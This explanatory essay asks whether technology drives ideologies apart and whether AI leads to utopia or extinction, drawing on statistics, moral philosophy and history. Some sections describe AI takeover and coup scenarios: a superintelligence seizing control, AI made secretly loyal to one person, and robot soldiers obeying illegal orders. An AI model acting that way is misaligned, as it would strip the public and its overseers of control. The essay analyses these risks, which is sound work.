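# Technology, extreme ideologies, and the claim that AI leads to utopia or extinction

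## The two claims and how they are connected

Two claims about extremes recur in writing on the long-term effects of technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). The extremising claim is that more powerful technology lets people with different values take those values further, so the worlds they would choose to build grow further apart. The utopia-or-extinction claim is that advanced AI will probably lead either to a superb future or to human extinction. This second claim is a forecast, while the first is about the distance between people's ideals, whether or not anyone ever realises them.

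A family decision illustrates the extremising claim. A brother and sister look after their elderly mother. Above all, the brother wants her to be content, while the sister wants her to live as she has chosen. For years they agree on nearly everything, such as a warm flat, a good doctor and visits on Sundays. Then a clinic offers a safe treatment that would leave their mother blissful for the rest of her life but indifferent to everything she used to care about. This gives the brother a reason to accept and the sister a reason to refuse. Their values haven't changed, but the treatment has created the first choice on which those values conflict.

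People who hold the utopia-or-extinction claim think that advanced AI resembles a dangerous operation. A patient with a failing heart can take tablets, which will probably leave them somewhat better or somewhat worse, or can have surgery that either gives them decades of healthy life or kills them. In outline, they reason that an AI far more capable than any human could end disease and poverty if it pursued the right goals, and could overcome all human resistance if it pursued the wrong ones.

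### Basic terms

A value system, or ideology, is a set of ideas about what is good or required that guides how a person or group uses power and resources. Religions, political creeds and moral theories all count, whether moderate or extreme, so a mild liberal has an ideology just as a revolutionary does.

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its makers or users intend. *the technology of liberalism*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, describes alignment as the ability to point an AI reliably at a goal. That goal need not be good, so an AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned with the tyrant. Solving alignment would therefore not settle whose goals the AI serves. The essay predicts that the values put into AI systems will be roughly those that the leaders of AI companies want,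 subject to whatever changes customers or governments force on them.

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. MacAskill and Assadi give three examples that humans could survive in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The world could fall under a stable global totalitarian regime and never escape. Evolutionary pressures could gradually eliminate everything of value. Or a superintelligence with the wrong goals could take control and create a future of almost no value, while keeping humans alive much as people conserve giant pandas.

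Under the same paper's definition, human extinction does not guarantee an existential catastrophe either. The definition concerns the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", so humans could in principle disappear while other minds carried on something worthwhile. The fear about AI mostly concerns cases where humans die and nothing of value replaces them, which count as existential catastrophes on either wording.

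Disempowerment is a permanent loss of human control over the future, with or without deaths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines "loss of control" more broadly, as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. If people could regain control at great cost, they would have suffered a loss of control but not disempowerment. Disempowerment also differs from existential catastrophe. The panda example includes both a loss of control and the near-worthless future that follows, and somebody could accept that the first is likely while doubting the second.

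Lock-in is an event after which certain values, institutions or shares of power become effectively permanent. MacAskill and Assadi regard the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI that can do most of the thinking work humans do) as a key candidate for such an event, particularly if humans hand control to AI systems, willingly or not. They also list a permanent world government, decisions about the legal rights of digital beings, and the division of resources in space. Lock-in could preserve good arrangements as well as bad ones. Lock-in matters to both claims because a disagreement between value systems has higher stakes when the losing side gets no second chance.

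### What "more extreme" can mean

People who say that technology makes ideologies more extreme may mean any of three things.

- **Belief.** People's convictions themselves become more extreme, as when a moderately devout person turns into a zealot.
- **Reach.** A group can carry out more of what it already believes. A government that has always wanted to know what its subjects say in private has the same wish after it replaces informers with automatic listening, but it can now satisfy far more of it.
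- **Divergence.** The worlds that different groups would bring about differ more from one another. The brother and sister are a small case.

Technology can change an ideology's reach without changing what its followers believe. A reply in the discussion of *long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with Nazi Germany. Although the Nazis used trains, bureaucracy and industrial logistics efficiently, the reply argues, people have used technology efficiently for their own ends since antiquity, and doing so is different from a commitment to reason and evidence. A fanatical regime can even advance its technology while its capacity for moral reflection decays.

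Greater technological power can also make societies more alike. Two governments with opposed ideologies may both want to rid their countries of smallpox, and a vaccine lets both succeed. Societies diverge when new technology gives them options that rival value systems rank differently.

The extremising claim is mainly about reach and divergence, so it can be true even if nobody radicalises. Technology may also change what people believe, for instance through propaganda, but that is a separate claim about psychology and needs its own support.

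Greater reach can lead to divergence because people can agree for a long time about which way to travel without agreeing on where to stop. In a political example, *the technology of liberalism* contrasts a concern for welfare, meaning the greatest good for the greatest number, with a concern for freedom, meaning a protected sphere for each person that others may not enter. Either concern is enough to justify the abolition of slavery, women's rights and opposition to wars of aggression. But the piece argues that the two lead to different places when taken to the limit, and that powerful AI might push the world towards that limit. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same argument about moral systems in general, in a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024).

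Theories of wellbeing follow the same pattern. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) sets out three. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains good conscious experiences. Preference-satisfactionists think it goes well when people get what they want. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, which count whether or not they feel pleasant. All three theories currently have similar practical implications, because money, education and health tend to serve all three aims. A civilisation that could design new kinds of minds would face choices on which the theories conflict, such as whether to create beings that feel constant bliss and know nothing.

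### Utopia by whose standard

Whether a future counts as a utopia depends on whose standard is applied. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people at any time are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. They live on an Earth whose natural environment has been restored and where animals suffer very little. Many readers would gladly live there. A religious traditionalist might object that abundance had destroyed every virtuous way of living. Someone who thinks that more happy lives make a better world might consider it far too small compared with a galaxy full of flourishing people.

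The disagreement is sharper over space. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that, from some environmentalist or suffering-focused standpoints, settling other star systems could be a moral catastrophe however people divided them up, and the only good outcome might be to leave most of the reachable cosmos as a nature preserve. For people who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock, leaving it unsettled would mean giving up most of the value that could be achieved.

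Standards also differ in their point of comparison. In ordinary speech, a utopia is a world enormously better than the present one. Moorhouse and MacAskill set a more demanding standard with "eutopia", a future with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future. They call a future with at least 50% of that value "mostly great". They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A world could therefore be enormously better than today's and still have well under half the value of the best feasible future.

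Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define percentages of value. Suppose someone could either have a particular future for sure or toss a fair coin, with eutopia on heads and early extinction on tails. If the coin toss is the better option, eutopia is more than twice as good as that future. By the same method, a future has 1% of the value of eutopia if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 1% chance of eutopia and a 99% chance of extinction. People in a future that is "close to worthless" in this sense may therefore have excellent lives. It counts as close to worthless because a possible alternative was so much better that a small chance of it would have been worth nearly certain extinction. Many people will find that hard to accept, and Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves say that a view with such consequences does not seem intuitively obvious to them.

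### How the claims fit together, and where they conflict

At face value, the two claims conflict. The extremising claim implies that there should be roughly as many extremes as there are value systems, but the utopia-or-extinction claim allows only two outcomes.

The claims fit together only if nearly all the other extremes are close to worthless when judged by one value system. The table gives a simple case with imaginary scores, where extinction is 0 and each value system's own ideal is 100.

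| World | Hedonist's score | Objective-list theorist's score |
|---|---|---|
| Beings in constant bliss, without knowledge or friendship | 100 | 1 |
| Rich lives of knowledge, friendship and achievement | 1 | 100 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |

Each judge considers one of the three worlds superb and the other two nearly worthless. The judges agree that the future is all or nothing but disagree completely about which world is the "all". If each 1 in the table were a 60, both judges would instead see an ideal world, a good world and extinction, and the many extremes would no longer collapse into two outcomes. The connection between the two claims therefore depends on whether each ideal would score nearer to 1 or to 60 under other real value systems.

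A well-known argument for low scores comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and whose warnings about AI Carlsmith examines. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile, meaning that losing just one dimension of what humans care about could make the future worthless. In one of his examples, the future's inhabitants cannot feel boredom, so they repeat a single perfect experience for eternity. In another, people live in machines that give them wonderful experiences but no contact with reality.

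Carlsmith replies that some of his friends have value systems that approve of such futures. By Yudkowsky's standard, those friends would destroy nearly everything of value if they had enough power. They would be "paperclippers", a term from the thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole universe into paperclips. Carlsmith asks what would stop the problem from spreading. People who agree that only pleasure matters might, after long reflection, split into factions with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, and each faction might regard a universe built by another as a waste. In the next essay of the series, Carlsmith describes this as a momentum towards calling more and more agents "misaligned", including humans. He does not endorse where this leads. He calls its assumptions questionable and thinks a great many humans would produce something far better than paperclips.

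If the low scores are right, the choice is between utopia and a nearly worthless future, and extinction is only one way to get a nearly worthless future. The hedonist in the table, for example, gives a 1 to a world full of living people who have friends and achievements. The scores therefore don't support the utopia-or-extinction claim as people usually state it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom MacAskill and Assadi quote, considers the broader possibility that likely scenarios divide sharply into "very good ones and very bad ones". MacAskill and Assadi call a precise version of that idea Dichotomy.

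The claim that AI leads to literal extinction needs a further premise, that a superintelligence could have goals of its own. It would then in effect hold one more value system, and its ideal world might not include humans, as in the paperclip story. Here both claims assume that a powerful agent who pushes one goal to its limit will produce a world that suits hardly anybody else.

A forecast also needs probabilities, and the table contains none. A good future could still be likely even if only a few of the possible extremes are good by a given standard. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes this point with the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The forecast also depends on whether a single value system shapes the whole future, since a world divided among several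 groups could be partly good by everyone's standards.

A person can consistently hold either claim without the other. Someone might believe that most humans would be happy enough in one another's ideal worlds, but that an AI with alien goals will probably kill everyone unless alignment succeeds. Someone else might believe that technology keeps pushing human ideals further apart, but that no group will ever have enough power to impose its own.

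## Why moral systems that agree in ordinary cases disagree in extreme ones

One explanation of the extremising claim starts from statistics. In *Why the tails come apart*, posted on the forum LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, Gregory Lewis (2014) asked why the person who ranks highest on one trait so rarely ranks highest on another, even when the two traits usually go together. The "tails" are the far ends of a distribution, where the rare cases lie. Tennis players with fast serves tend to do well, yet those with the fastest serves on record were not the best of their time. Height helps in basketball, but many thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player and do not play in the league.

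### Why one person rarely tops both lists

Lewis finds this pattern almost everywhere. He thinks it arises because other things matter too, and because very few people are extreme on any one trait. Too much of a good thing can also do harm. Very tall people may be less agile, for instance. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common, but he doubts that they explain such a widespread pattern.

In his simplified model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated to each other. Scores are in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average. Suppose ten people score 4 on intelligence and about 500 score 3. About one person in 44 scores 2 or more on conscientiousness, so the group of ten probably contains nobody who does, while the group of 500 should contain about eleven. Someone who scores 3 on intelligence and 2 on conscientiousness has a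 total of 5, and is richer than someone who scores 4 and 0. The ten are still richer on average than the 500, but the richest person probably comes from the 500.

A simple formula gives the size of the effect when both traits follow the bell-shaped normal distribution together and both use this standardised scale:

E[Y | X = x] = ρx

The left-hand side is the average score on trait Y among people who score x on trait X. The symbol ρ is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the two scores always match. If ρ is 0.9, people who score 2 on X score 1.8 on Y on average, and people who score 6 on X score 5.4. The gap between the two scores triples, from 0.2 to 0.6, but remains a tenth of x. It looks larger as a difference in rank. About one person in 30 million scores above 5.4 on Y, so in a world of eight billion, about 270 people would.

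A reader pointed out that the original post, *Why the tails come apart*, mistakenly uses R-square (the square of the correlation) where the formula needs the correlation itself. Its worked example, in which a score of 4 on one trait goes with an expected score of 2 on the other, is correct for a correlation of 0.5. But a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation in the outcome, not the half stated in the post.

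The chance that one person ranks first on two correlated traits also depends on the size of the group. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online essay on the statistics of record-holders, estimates this chance using simulations. With two people and a correlation of 0.5, it is two in three. With about 70 people, it is only one in two even at a correlation of 0.9. As the group grows without limit, the chance falls towards one divided by the number of people, as if the traits were unrelated. According to *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014), the statistician Sibuya observed in 1960 that this independence at the extremes holds for normally distributed pairs whenever the correlation is below 1.

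Even so, two value systems with different favourite policies can each score the other's favourite highly. Suppose two systems each score a million possible policies, and their scores have a correlation of 0.9. They will probably have different favourites. But the first system's favourite will be about 4.9 standard deviations better than an average policy by its own standard, and that policy's expected score under the second system is about 4.4 standard deviations above average. Followers of the second system could therefore expect about nine-tenths of the improvement that their own favourite would bring.

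### From traits to moral systems

Four years later, Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) applied the idea to concepts, beginning with happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries when they ask how meaningful people's lives are. Happiness is still a meaningful concept, because people agree that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

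According to Alexander, people learn the word "happy" from clear cases, which fit several definitions equally well. One child's concept might lean towards satisfaction with life and another's towards pleasant feelings. As adults, both would say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. They might answer 99.9% of such questions identically and not notice that they meant different things until somebody asked them to compare Costa Rica with Finland.

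Alexander thinks that people learn morality from roughly the same examples, such as that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, and that every serious moral system fits these examples. He adds that fitting them is a large part of what people mean when they call a moral system plausible. If so, the agreement is partly a result of selection, since a system that approved of robbing the poor would have few followers. Agreement on the familiar examples is then weak evidence that the surviving systems have anything deeper in common.

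He takes three moral systems to their extremes to show where they disagree. Utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare, leads to a universe full of rats on heroin. Religious morality leads to people spending all their time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Deontology, which puts rules and duties before consequences, leads to everybody having to be a libertarian. These conclusions are as much jokes as derivations, and the last is much less extreme than the others, but each starts from a principle that also supports giving to charity.

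Alexander compares this to the rail map of the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, passengers can take any train, because all the lines share a route. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. People who have faced only ordinary cases have stayed on the shared stretch, so it has never mattered whether they think of morality as "follow the Red Line" or "follow the Green Line".

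The map also explains why extreme outcomes often repel the very person whose principle leads to them, which disagreement between groups cannot explain. Alexander describes his own moral sense as an instruction to follow all the lines at once, which is easy on the stretch they share and impossible after they diverge. Utilitarianism seemed adequate to him as long as creating and destroying people was difficult. Once it becomes easy, one version implies that we should create as many happy people as possible, and another that we should create nobody, so that nobody suffers. He finds both awful. On this account, a utilitarian who gained unlimited power might recoil from the utilitarian ideal.

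A commenter on Alexander's essay objected that the disgust must come from somewhere, since people with no underlying moral system should shrug at both versions and accept whichever came to mind first. Another commenter, gjm, replied that people can have moral reactions without having a system. A person may feel immediate horror at an outcome and, after careful thought, still have no settled judgement about it. Several copies of that person, given the same arguments, might even reach different verdicts. If gjm is right, some apparent conflicts between firm ideals in extreme cases occur because people have no firm ideal for those cases, and talk of "the" world that a value system would build assumes a more definite ideal than its followers have.

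### What correlation leaves unexplained

Alexander himself doubts that Lewis's statistics describe the moral case. The person with the strongest grip still has strong arms, but a universe of euphoric nervous tissue is an abomination from a religious point of view, not the second-best outcome. Correlated scores produce mild disagreement, as in the example of the million policies, where each side thinks highly of the other's favourite. The rail map illustrates a sharper disagreement but doesn't explain how people could agree so closely for so long and then want opposite things.

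An explanation needs some consideration that is tiny in familiar cases and dominant in remote ones. The brother and sister who disagree about their mother's treatment can serve again. Let x stand for how far medicine goes in making people content, from ordinary painkillers at 1 to permanent bliss at 200. Let the brother's and the sister's values be

V1 = x + 0.01x² and V2 = x − 0.01x²

The brother and sister both count relief from distress as a gain, which is the shared x. The small second term reflects what happens to the rest of a person's character, which the brother counts as a further gain and the sister counts as a loss.

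| x | Brother's value (V1) | Sister's value (V2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 |
| 200 | 600 | −200 |

At x = 1 the two values differ by 0.02, too little for either person to notice. The sister's value peaks at 50, and beyond 100 she would prefer no medicine at all. If every level from 0 to 5 is equally common, the correlation between V1 and V2 is above 0.999, but over the range from 0 to 200 it is about −0.95. A researcher who studied only the lower range would find almost perfect agreement and could not foresee the quarrel.

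The same researcher could not rule out lasting agreement either. Suppose a cousin's values are x + 0.012x². The cousin also matches the sister closely at x = 1, but at x = 200 the cousin's value is 680, which is positive, like the brother's 600. Past agreement can therefore precede either conflict or continued agreement, depending on the part of each value system that ordinary life hardly tests.

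Extremes do not always make things diverge. In the comments on *Why the tails come apart*, a reader simulated a trait with far more extreme values than a normal distribution allows, then added a little random noise to produce the outcome. Extreme scores on the trait predicted extreme outcomes very well. Lewis replied that the trait varied so much more than the noise that the noise had little effect. Another reader mentioned stock markets, where different industries move largely independently in normal times but crash together in a crisis. Shared values can also dominate in extreme cases. Most value systems would probably agree more firmly about a plague that threatened to kill everyone than about hospital budgets.

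The argument for divergence therefore depends on showing that real value systems contain hidden terms with opposite signs. Alexander's strongest example is the value of creating new people. A utilitarian's view of that value affects few decisions while nobody can create people at will, but it could decide nearly everything for someone who could fill planets. He doesn't show that most value systems contain such a term. The only data on values in his essay, the happiness surveys, come closer to the mild kind of disagreement. Moral systems may also agree on fewer ordinary cases than his map suggests, since abortion already divides people who agree about theft and charity, without any exotic technology.

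### Where technology comes in

Alexander adds technology to Lewis's statistical argument when he imagines people deciding how to arrange the world once they have become all-powerful. He thinks that humanity has so far, mercifully, stayed among the cases where moral systems agree. One of his readers disagreed about the timing and suggested changing the essay's title so that the metaphor would be for "Earth since 1800" instead of for life. Drugs and devices that act directly on pleasure, and alternatives to factory farming, raise ethical questions that people did not face a few hundred years ago, because these questions depend on modern technology and modern economies. The reader argues that in those days Jesuits and Confucians could meet in China and agree on what a prudent man was like. Each new technology changes the set of moral situations that people can get into, so old rules become hard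 to apply even though they have not become false. The reader expects it to get harder each decade to hold rival moral ideas together.

The comment describes a mechanism but gives little evidence for the date. Catholics and Protestants fought long wars well before 1800, and steam power had nothing to do with what divided them. The date makes more sense if it applies only to disputes that a new option made possible, as with the clinic's treatment.

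In the two equations, technology raises the largest x that anyone can reach. It can also make following a single line more tempting, because better tools make it easier to do very well on one narrow measure. A society that used such tools on itself might drop long-standing values that the measure left out, even if they had been very useful. An AI with an incomplete goal raises a similar worry.

Technology sometimes removes moral conflicts instead of creating them. A reader of Alexander's essay suggests that correcting genetic flaws could make abortion less desired. Parents and doctors who disagree bitterly about ending a pregnancy because of a genetic flaw might agree on curing it. The claim that technology makes ideologies more extreme holds only if new options create more of these conflicts than they remove, and neither Lewis nor Alexander tries to count them.

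### If one moral system is correct

Alexander limits his conclusion to people who share his view of ethics. He is a subjectivist, which for him means that moral thinking has to fit people's own conception of morality. When that conception supports conflicting conclusions, he has no further standard to consult. Ethical naturalists believe that moral facts are part of the natural world and can be discovered, like facts about health. Alexander tells them to "just do the thing that's actually ethical". Other moral realists, who also hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, can say the same. On their view, one moral system is right even in the cases where the systems disagree, and people who follow the others are mistaken.

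If moral realism is true, moral systems can still diverge, but at least some of them are mistaken. Even if the Red Line is correct, people on the Green Line will still travel to Warm Springs when they get the chance, because the extremising claim is about the worlds people would choose, whether or not they are right. A realist also has to find out which line is right, and familiar examples cannot settle that because every line fits them. General arguments about consistency or impartiality might help, and some realists expect careful reflection to bring people into agreement. Without such evidence, realism raises the stakes, because a civilisation could energetically follow a plausible principle and be wrong.

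A different comment on the essay suggests that the problem may be more basic than a choice between lines. It describes a robot that represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and has the goal of reducing the number of blue ones. The real world contains no such grid, so it is unclear what would meet that goal. People who care about the total amount of happiness in the universe would be in the same position if no such total existed. A value system might then not identify any ideal world, and two such systems could hardly have very different ideals.

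### Staying where moral systems agree

Another response is to avoid the extremes. One commenter refuses to say whether he would kill himself to save a thousand babies from a thousand years of torture, because he finds both outcomes repugnant, and says the only good answer is to get out of such situations. In his view, no morality works in every possible world. Moral codes developed over a long time in a world with certain features, and he thinks people should preserve those features and extend them carefully, so that an acceptable choice is nearly always available.

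This is sensible advice for most people. Someone whose principles seem to require drugging the whole population has more reason to doubt the principles, or their own reasoning, than to do it. A person with ordinary powers also loses little by being cautious, since they could never have brought about the remote outcomes.

The advice helps less as power grows. Somebody able to remake the world has no area of moral agreement to stay within, because leaving things as they are becomes one option among many and needs a defence like any other, as the dispute over settling other star systems shows. A moderate ruler might try to give everyone somewhat more of what most moral systems value, such as health, knowledge and long life, without pushing any of them to the limit. That would avoid the rats and the cubes, but it would not settle how many people to create or how much more would be too much.

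Another comment on Alexander's essay offers a rule for that last question: scale a set of value systems so that they roughly agree about ordinary cases, then choose the option with the highest minimum score. The commenter claims that this at least guarantees a result no worse than the familiar world. For the brother and sister, the rule picks x = 50, where the sister's value is 25 and the brother's is 75. Both are far better off than at x = 1. The brother gives up the 600 he could have had at x = 200, and the sister avoids the loss of 200 she would have had there.

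The result depends heavily on who is in the set. Suppose an aunt's values are x − 0.1x², which gives 0.9 at x = 1, close enough to the others that she seems to agree with them in ordinary cases. Her value peaks at x = 5, and the rule now stops everybody at that point. Compared with x = 50, the brother's value falls from 75 to 5.25 and the sister's from 25 to 4.75, while the aunt's rises from −200 to 2.5. Anyone who applied the rule would first have to decide whether the aunt belonged in the set, and her opinions about ordinary medicine would barely help them decide.

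## How technology widens what an ideology can do

A movement or government that wants to take its values further faces practical limits. It may lack money or skill, its soldiers may refuse orders, it may attract few followers, or its leader may die. People have used technology to loosen all these limits, and AI could loosen them further.

### Cheaper means

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, wanted to kill far more people than it could. It had trained scientists, plenty of money and a belief that mass death would redeem humanity. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but they had grown a strain used in animal vaccines, and no one is known to have fallen ill. In 1995 they released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people.

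A group that could use AI to find out why its microbial culture had failed, or that its strain was harmless, would have some of the help that once required a state laboratory. Health officials could use the same AI to spot an outbreak and design a treatment, so wider access to this help need not favour fanatics. The danger is greatest where attack is easier than defence and a group that already wants mass death lacks only the expertise.

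### Enforcement and surveillance

Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept an unusually complete population register for ordinary administration. It included names, addresses and religion, and after Germany invaded in 1940, the Nazi occupiers used it to find Jews. They and their helpers murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians also point to the flat, crowded Dutch landscape and to differences in how Germany governed the two countries, so the register explains only part of the gap.

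Listening to people takes much more work than looking them up. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 90,000 people full time, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and ran a larger network of informers. A person had to listen to each recording and read each letter. Software that transcribes and summarises speech removes most of that work, so a government might be able to monitor everyone for what it once cost to monitor a minority.

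Many ideologies make demands that their officials cannot enforce. A regime may forbid private prayer or jokes about the leader but have too few staff to catch anyone except the careless. Life under the regime is then less extreme than its official doctrine. Automatic monitoring would let the regime enforce that doctrine fully without changing it.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse

A regime that knows everything about its subjects still needs people to arrest them. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil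 servants and workers, and the report argues that advanced AI could end that dependence.

Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey them. In one of the report's scenarios, a country facing a hostile rival buys robot soldiers. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will therefore carry out some illegal orders, including ones that make a coup possible.

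If AI systems did the engineering at an AI company, its head could also order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to one person. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually an army would buy systems that obeyed someone outside its chain of command. A small group might also keep the best tools for hacking, weapons design and strategy to itself. Plotters might need only a fraction of a country's military robots, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

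These arguments concern AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields, and the first two routes also require governments or armies to hand over important work to it. The Forethought researchers expect strong pressure to build systems that obey the law. They also think countermeasures could make the risk very low, for example if armies buy from several suppliers and no single person commands enough machines to stage a coup. They explain how a coup could happen but do not establish how likely governments are to neglect those precautions.

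AI could make an ideology more likely to take power and also reduce its need to compromise afterwards. A ruler who needs supporters has to keep them content, perhaps with money or exemptions from the harshest rules. These bargains push policy towards what many people can accept. After an AI-enabled coup, the ruler could replace even close allies with loyal machines and would no longer have to bargain, so one person's beliefs, including the oddest ones, could guide a whole state.

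The ruler might also lose control. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong version of the report, points out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use humans to keep it in check. A human coup could therefore make it easier for misaligned systems to take power.

### Rule that outlasts the ruler

Stalin died in March 1953, and within weeks his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. Mao died in 1976, and by the early 1980s his successors had dismantled collective farming. A founder can leave a written doctrine behind, but later readers reinterpret it to suit themselves.

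Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could remove these sources of change. Computers can already keep a file unchanged for as long as somebody maintains the copies and corrects errors. Because a text leaves room for interpretation, an institution could also store an AI system, or perhaps a detailed simulation of the founder's brain, and ask it what the text was meant to require. Many copies could check one another and restore any that had drifted. An institution run by such systems would have no ageing leaders and no successors with ideas of their own. The paper concludes that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless an outside power disrupted it.

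Their conclusion is about what would be technically feasible. Somebody would still have to want such an institution, know how to align its AI systems and be strong enough to keep rivals from interfering. The institution could preserve a free constitution as well as a dictatorship. It will probably appeal most to people who feel certain they are right, because anyone who expects to learn something has a reason to leave room for change.

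### Whether technology only amplifies

In all of these cases, people had their aims first and then found better means. In *Geek Heresy* (2015), the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India, argues more generally that technology mainly amplifies human forces that are already present. He reached this conclusion after years of projects that brought computers to poor schools and villages. Computers helped schools with good teachers and committed managers, but they did not fix badly run ones.

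Technology can push two groups' preferred outcomes further apart just by amplifying what each group can do, even if neither changes its mind. Suppose two groups want to move a society in opposite directions, with strengths of +2 and −2, and technology multiplies both by ten. Their preferred outcomes go from 4 apart to 40 apart. If both groups want +2, as with ending smallpox, their preferred outcomes stay the same as each other however large the multiplier becomes.

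Several critics writing in the early Cold War thought that technology also changes what people want. In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean any method that people choose because it is efficient. He argued that once efficiency becomes the standard for everything, people stop asking what a method is for, and the available methods determine their goals. Hannah Arendt argued in *The Human Condition* (1958) that a carpenter rightly sees a tree as material for a table, but that people who extend this habit to the whole world come to see nothing as valuable in itself.

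Other critics focused on comfort. Herbert Marcuse, in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), argued that industrial society creates needs it can satisfy, so people lose the wish to oppose it. Lewis Mumford contrasted small tools that their users control with large centralised systems that offer abundance in return for obedience. If they are right, technology may make ideologies more alike, because communists and capitalists end up running similar factories for people who want similar goods. Their accounts are hard to test, since almost any widespread desire can count as one the system created.

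The political scientist James Scott gave technology a more limited role. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he argued that the most tragic state schemes combine four conditions:

- officials have simplified society into maps, registers and standard categories that they can read from the centre;
- planners have great confidence that science entitles them to redesign human life;
- an authoritarian government is willing and able to use force on behalf of the plan;
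- civil society is too weak to resist.

One of Scott's cases is Tanzania, where the government moved at least five million rural people into planned villages in the 1970s. The plans ignored what farmers knew about their own land, and food production suffered. AI could strengthen the first condition and supply some of the force in the third, while surveillance could help bring about the fourth. People still have to supply the confidence in the second. Scott's account therefore explains how a population register can help one government pay pensions and another hunt down a minority.

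### Recruitment and persuasion

If technology does change people's aims, the most obvious way is through persuasion. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the radio station RTLM encouraged its listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the station with similar villages where hills blocked the signal. In a 2014 paper, he estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of participation in the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators. The broadcasts may have made listeners hate Tutsi, or they may have shown people who already hated them that the authorities would approve of the killing. The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed convicted perpetrators, gave more weight to face-to-face pressure.

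Experiments on social media have found smaller effects. Around the 2020 American election, Meta let outside academics change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, some of them saw the newest posts first instead of posts chosen by an algorithm. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political views did not become detectably more or less polarised.

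Two related experiments had similar results. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on several attitudes, including how extreme people's ideology was. Allcott and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, had some users leave the platforms for six weeks before the vote and found almost no effect on polarisation. These experiments were large and careful, but they lasted only weeks or months, and most of the adults in them already had settled views. Meta had also temporarily changed its algorithms to limit misinformation. These results are little evidence of how ten years of social media affects someone who starts at thirteen.

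Later studies of X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser tool to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and users who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues assigned users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on made some of users' political opinions more conservative but did not significantly change their dislike of the other party.

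Conversations with AI have stronger effects on opinion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British participants. Special training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' factual claims less accurate. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

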